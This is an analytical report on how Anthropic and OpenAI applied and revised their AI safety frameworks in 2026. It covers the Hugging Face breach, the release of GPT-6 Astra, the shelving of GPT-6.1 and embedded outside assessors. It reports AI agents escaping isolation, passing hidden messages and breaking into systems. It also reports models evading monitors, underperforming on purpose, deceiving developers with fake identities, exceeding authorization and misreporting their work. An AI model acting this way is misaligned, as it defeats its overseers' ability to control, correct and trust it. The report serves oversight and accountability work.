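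By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had replaced the two-years-in-one test with its conditions about replacing research staff and doubling the pace of progress, plausibly through automation. These conditions are closer to what people fear about automated research, but they require a forecast and a judgment about causes, which pressure can sway more easily than a test of what a model can do. By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, crossing it no longer implied a pause.

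Version 3.0 of the policy also stopped mentioning cyber operations, an ability that Anthropic had previously kept under "active assessment" without making it a formal category. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thought it likely to lead to catastrophe. Within months, hacking by AI systems was the most pressing practical problem for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Unauthorized access to a few companies is not a catastrophe, so that view may still be right, but the episode shows how quickly a list of dangers can go out of date.

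A developer could revise its thresholds without losing the benefit of having set them. For example, it could report results under both the old and new wording for a year, or refuse to loosen a threshold while any of its models was close to it.

### Was the promise ever binding?

Much of the anger at Anthropic came from people who had believed its promise. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound the company in advance. Another thought that people had made career decisions because of the policy, and that nobody would have expected a revision to remove the if-then rule itself. Critics had assumed that revisions would adjust the safeguards as Anthropic learned more.

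Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he had always seen the first policy as an early version, and would have predicted that it would change almost beyond recognition, as his other large projects had. He had also hoped that the policies would lead to regulation by building wide agreement that developers should pause under certain conditions. In earlier writing, he had recommended escape clauses for when a less careful developer was about to overtake a more careful one. He was surprised that he had seen so few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on those promises.

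Karnofsky's earlier writing supports this account of his own views, and one of his critics agreed that he had been consistent in conversation. Neither shows what his colleagues told other people, and they could have presented the policy as firm while he regarded it as provisional.

The critic's more basic complaint was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The critic argued that Anthropic should therefore have described the policy from the start as a statement of its current intentions. This is too strict as a general rule, since laws bind people even though legislatures can repeal them. But a legislature has to follow a procedure that others can see and contest. A developer could copy this by promising six months' notice before it weakens a safeguard, or by giving an outside body a vote on the change.

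Some critics thought Anthropic should have tried to build the missing political support by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic really believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, then by its own reasoning it should do more to get it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI did not withdraw its framework, but in July 2026, while testing its models' hacking skills internally, it discovered a gap in how it protected its own research. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

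Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the size of its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which were copies of the model working on separate tasks, from one another and from the internet. The agents left each other messages in files on an internal service that supplies software components. They also reached the internet through that service, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

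OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. This early judgment erred on the dangerous side, like the outdated tests in the invented example, so sticking to it would have been worse than changing it.

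### Astra, from warning to release

The incident did not involve Astra, but OpenAI discovered Astra's hacking ability a month later, while it was still tightening its controls.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
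| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and testing its most capable models after one got limited internet access |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and signed agreements with outside assessors |

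Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

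OpenAI made its finding on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking capabilities.

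The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. The new monitoring runs classifiers on every piece of text the model produces. These small programs look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

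By 1 September, testing had removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an attack in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. In the same document, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

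The safeguards covered both misuse and misalignment. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the July break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also used monitors to stop suspicious actions by the released model.

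OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports a larger comparison using more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks based on internal use. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol, but it was harder to monitor. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

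### Which standards did OpenAI apply?

OpenAI applied the capability threshold it had set in advance, and did so cautiously, acting before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. The standard held, in the sense that it caused delay and expense, despite an escape clause for cases where rivals are less careful. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* had drawn attention to this clause in 2025, but OpenAI's September statements on Astra did not rely on it.

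The second standard required sufficient safeguards, both during development and before release. The framework did not specify the safeguards for the Critical level, so this standard was much less settled in advance than the first. OpenAI halted part of the work, wrote stronger requirements and then judged that it had met them. It released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical ability.

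The speed does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had been improving its defences against hacking since February, when it released the first model it treated as High, one level below Critical. But a commitment that sets only when safeguards are required leaves the most important decision, which safeguards are sufficient, until the pressure is greatest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, had said that even for High models it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

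OpenAI's third standard was improvement on the previous model. Improvement alone is not enough for release under the framework, but much of the evidence OpenAI published about Astra's alignment consisted of such improvements.

People also disagree about who was there to apply the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. The company says the team still exists.

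Other developers did not follow OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

### Why "better aligned than its predecessor" is not enough

A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because the harm also depends on what it can do when it misbehaves. For a single task, the chance of harm that nobody stops is roughly:

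chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt would work × chance that the monitors miss it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model attempts something harmful in 1 task in 10,000, that 10% of attempts would work, and that the monitors miss 10% of those. The old model then causes one harm per million tasks. The new model attempts harm half as often, but 40% of its attempts would work and the monitors miss 20% of those. It causes four harms per million tasks, so the risk per task has quadrupled even though the new model is better aligned. If customers also give the new model three times as many tasks, it causes 12 times as many harms in total, and those harms may be more serious.

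Astra improved on the first of these factors in OpenAI's tests, but it also became better at hacking and its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI added safeguards to compensate, so the real risk may not have risen. The comparison with Sol cannot confirm this, however, and the halved number of flags does not give an absolute rate.

Fewer flags could even reflect weaker detection. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and reviewers recognized 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, the second would get half as many flags with no difference in behaviour. Weaker detection is unlikely to fully explain Astra's fewer flags. OpenAI observed the evasion mostly in tests with instructions to evade, and Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, such as the one modelled on the July incident.

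The result of a comparison also depends on the test. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but a researcher at the institute said it also attacked targets it had called real. OpenAI's tests therefore supported its claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but the institute's tests contradicted that claim for at least one kind of behaviour.

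### The model that fell short

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The timing was awkward because OpenAI held DevDay, its event for software developers, the next day. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

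Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is the source of what is known about the standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that exceeds its authorization and hides it is harder to correct than one with either fault alone. Jackson's account also gives no passing score, so outsiders know that the results got worse but not how bad a result OpenAI would have accepted.

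Comparing the model with the previous one was useful in this case. Such a comparison cannot show that a risk is low, but it can stop a developer from accepting a little more misbehaviour with each version, as long as the developer doesn't lower the baseline. If OpenAI had compared the next version with GPT-6.1 instead of GPT-6, a model worse than anything it had released could have counted as an improvement.

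When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it again used GPT-6 Astra as the comparison. It reported that the new model scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, the new model was more likely to leave out problems that had obstructed its work. GPT-6.1 had failed partly on honest reporting, so OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that had declined somewhat in that area. The company added instructions to its coding tool that made these omissions much less frequent. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the company weighed the results differently.

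OpenAI's written rules have changed more slowly than its practice. In August, it promised to extend its Preparedness Framework to cover training and internal use more fully. In late September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before any further frontier reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November account of its controls describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

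Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make such decisions. A company that holds back a model loses business to rivals that may be less careful, and the public has to trust it to do the same next time. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

### Can outside assessors check these decisions?

Developers have started to give outsiders access. After Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, which have different tasks.

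- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas to examine, including whether training rewards models for subverting their controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
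- Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it will check how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers intended.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

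Transluce's review is most relevant to GPT-6.1, because the decision to shelve that model depended on internal alignment tests. If those tests miss common forms of deception, a model that passes them may be no safer than the one that failed. METR could find problems during training, when OpenAI can still change course. Testing the finished model lacks this advantage, and Apollo Research says it could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

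OpenAI has given outside assessors less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

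OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

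The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge, and he takes OpenAI's failure to mention the pledge as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

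GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It also recommends that assessors cover model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. By comparison, OpenAI's pilots run for a limited time and cover parts of this.

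Under the announced terms, the assessors examine evidence and publish findings, while OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model. The assessors also started too late to check OpenAI's 2026 decisions. Apollo's four-month assessment runs into 2027, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month it announced the agreements.
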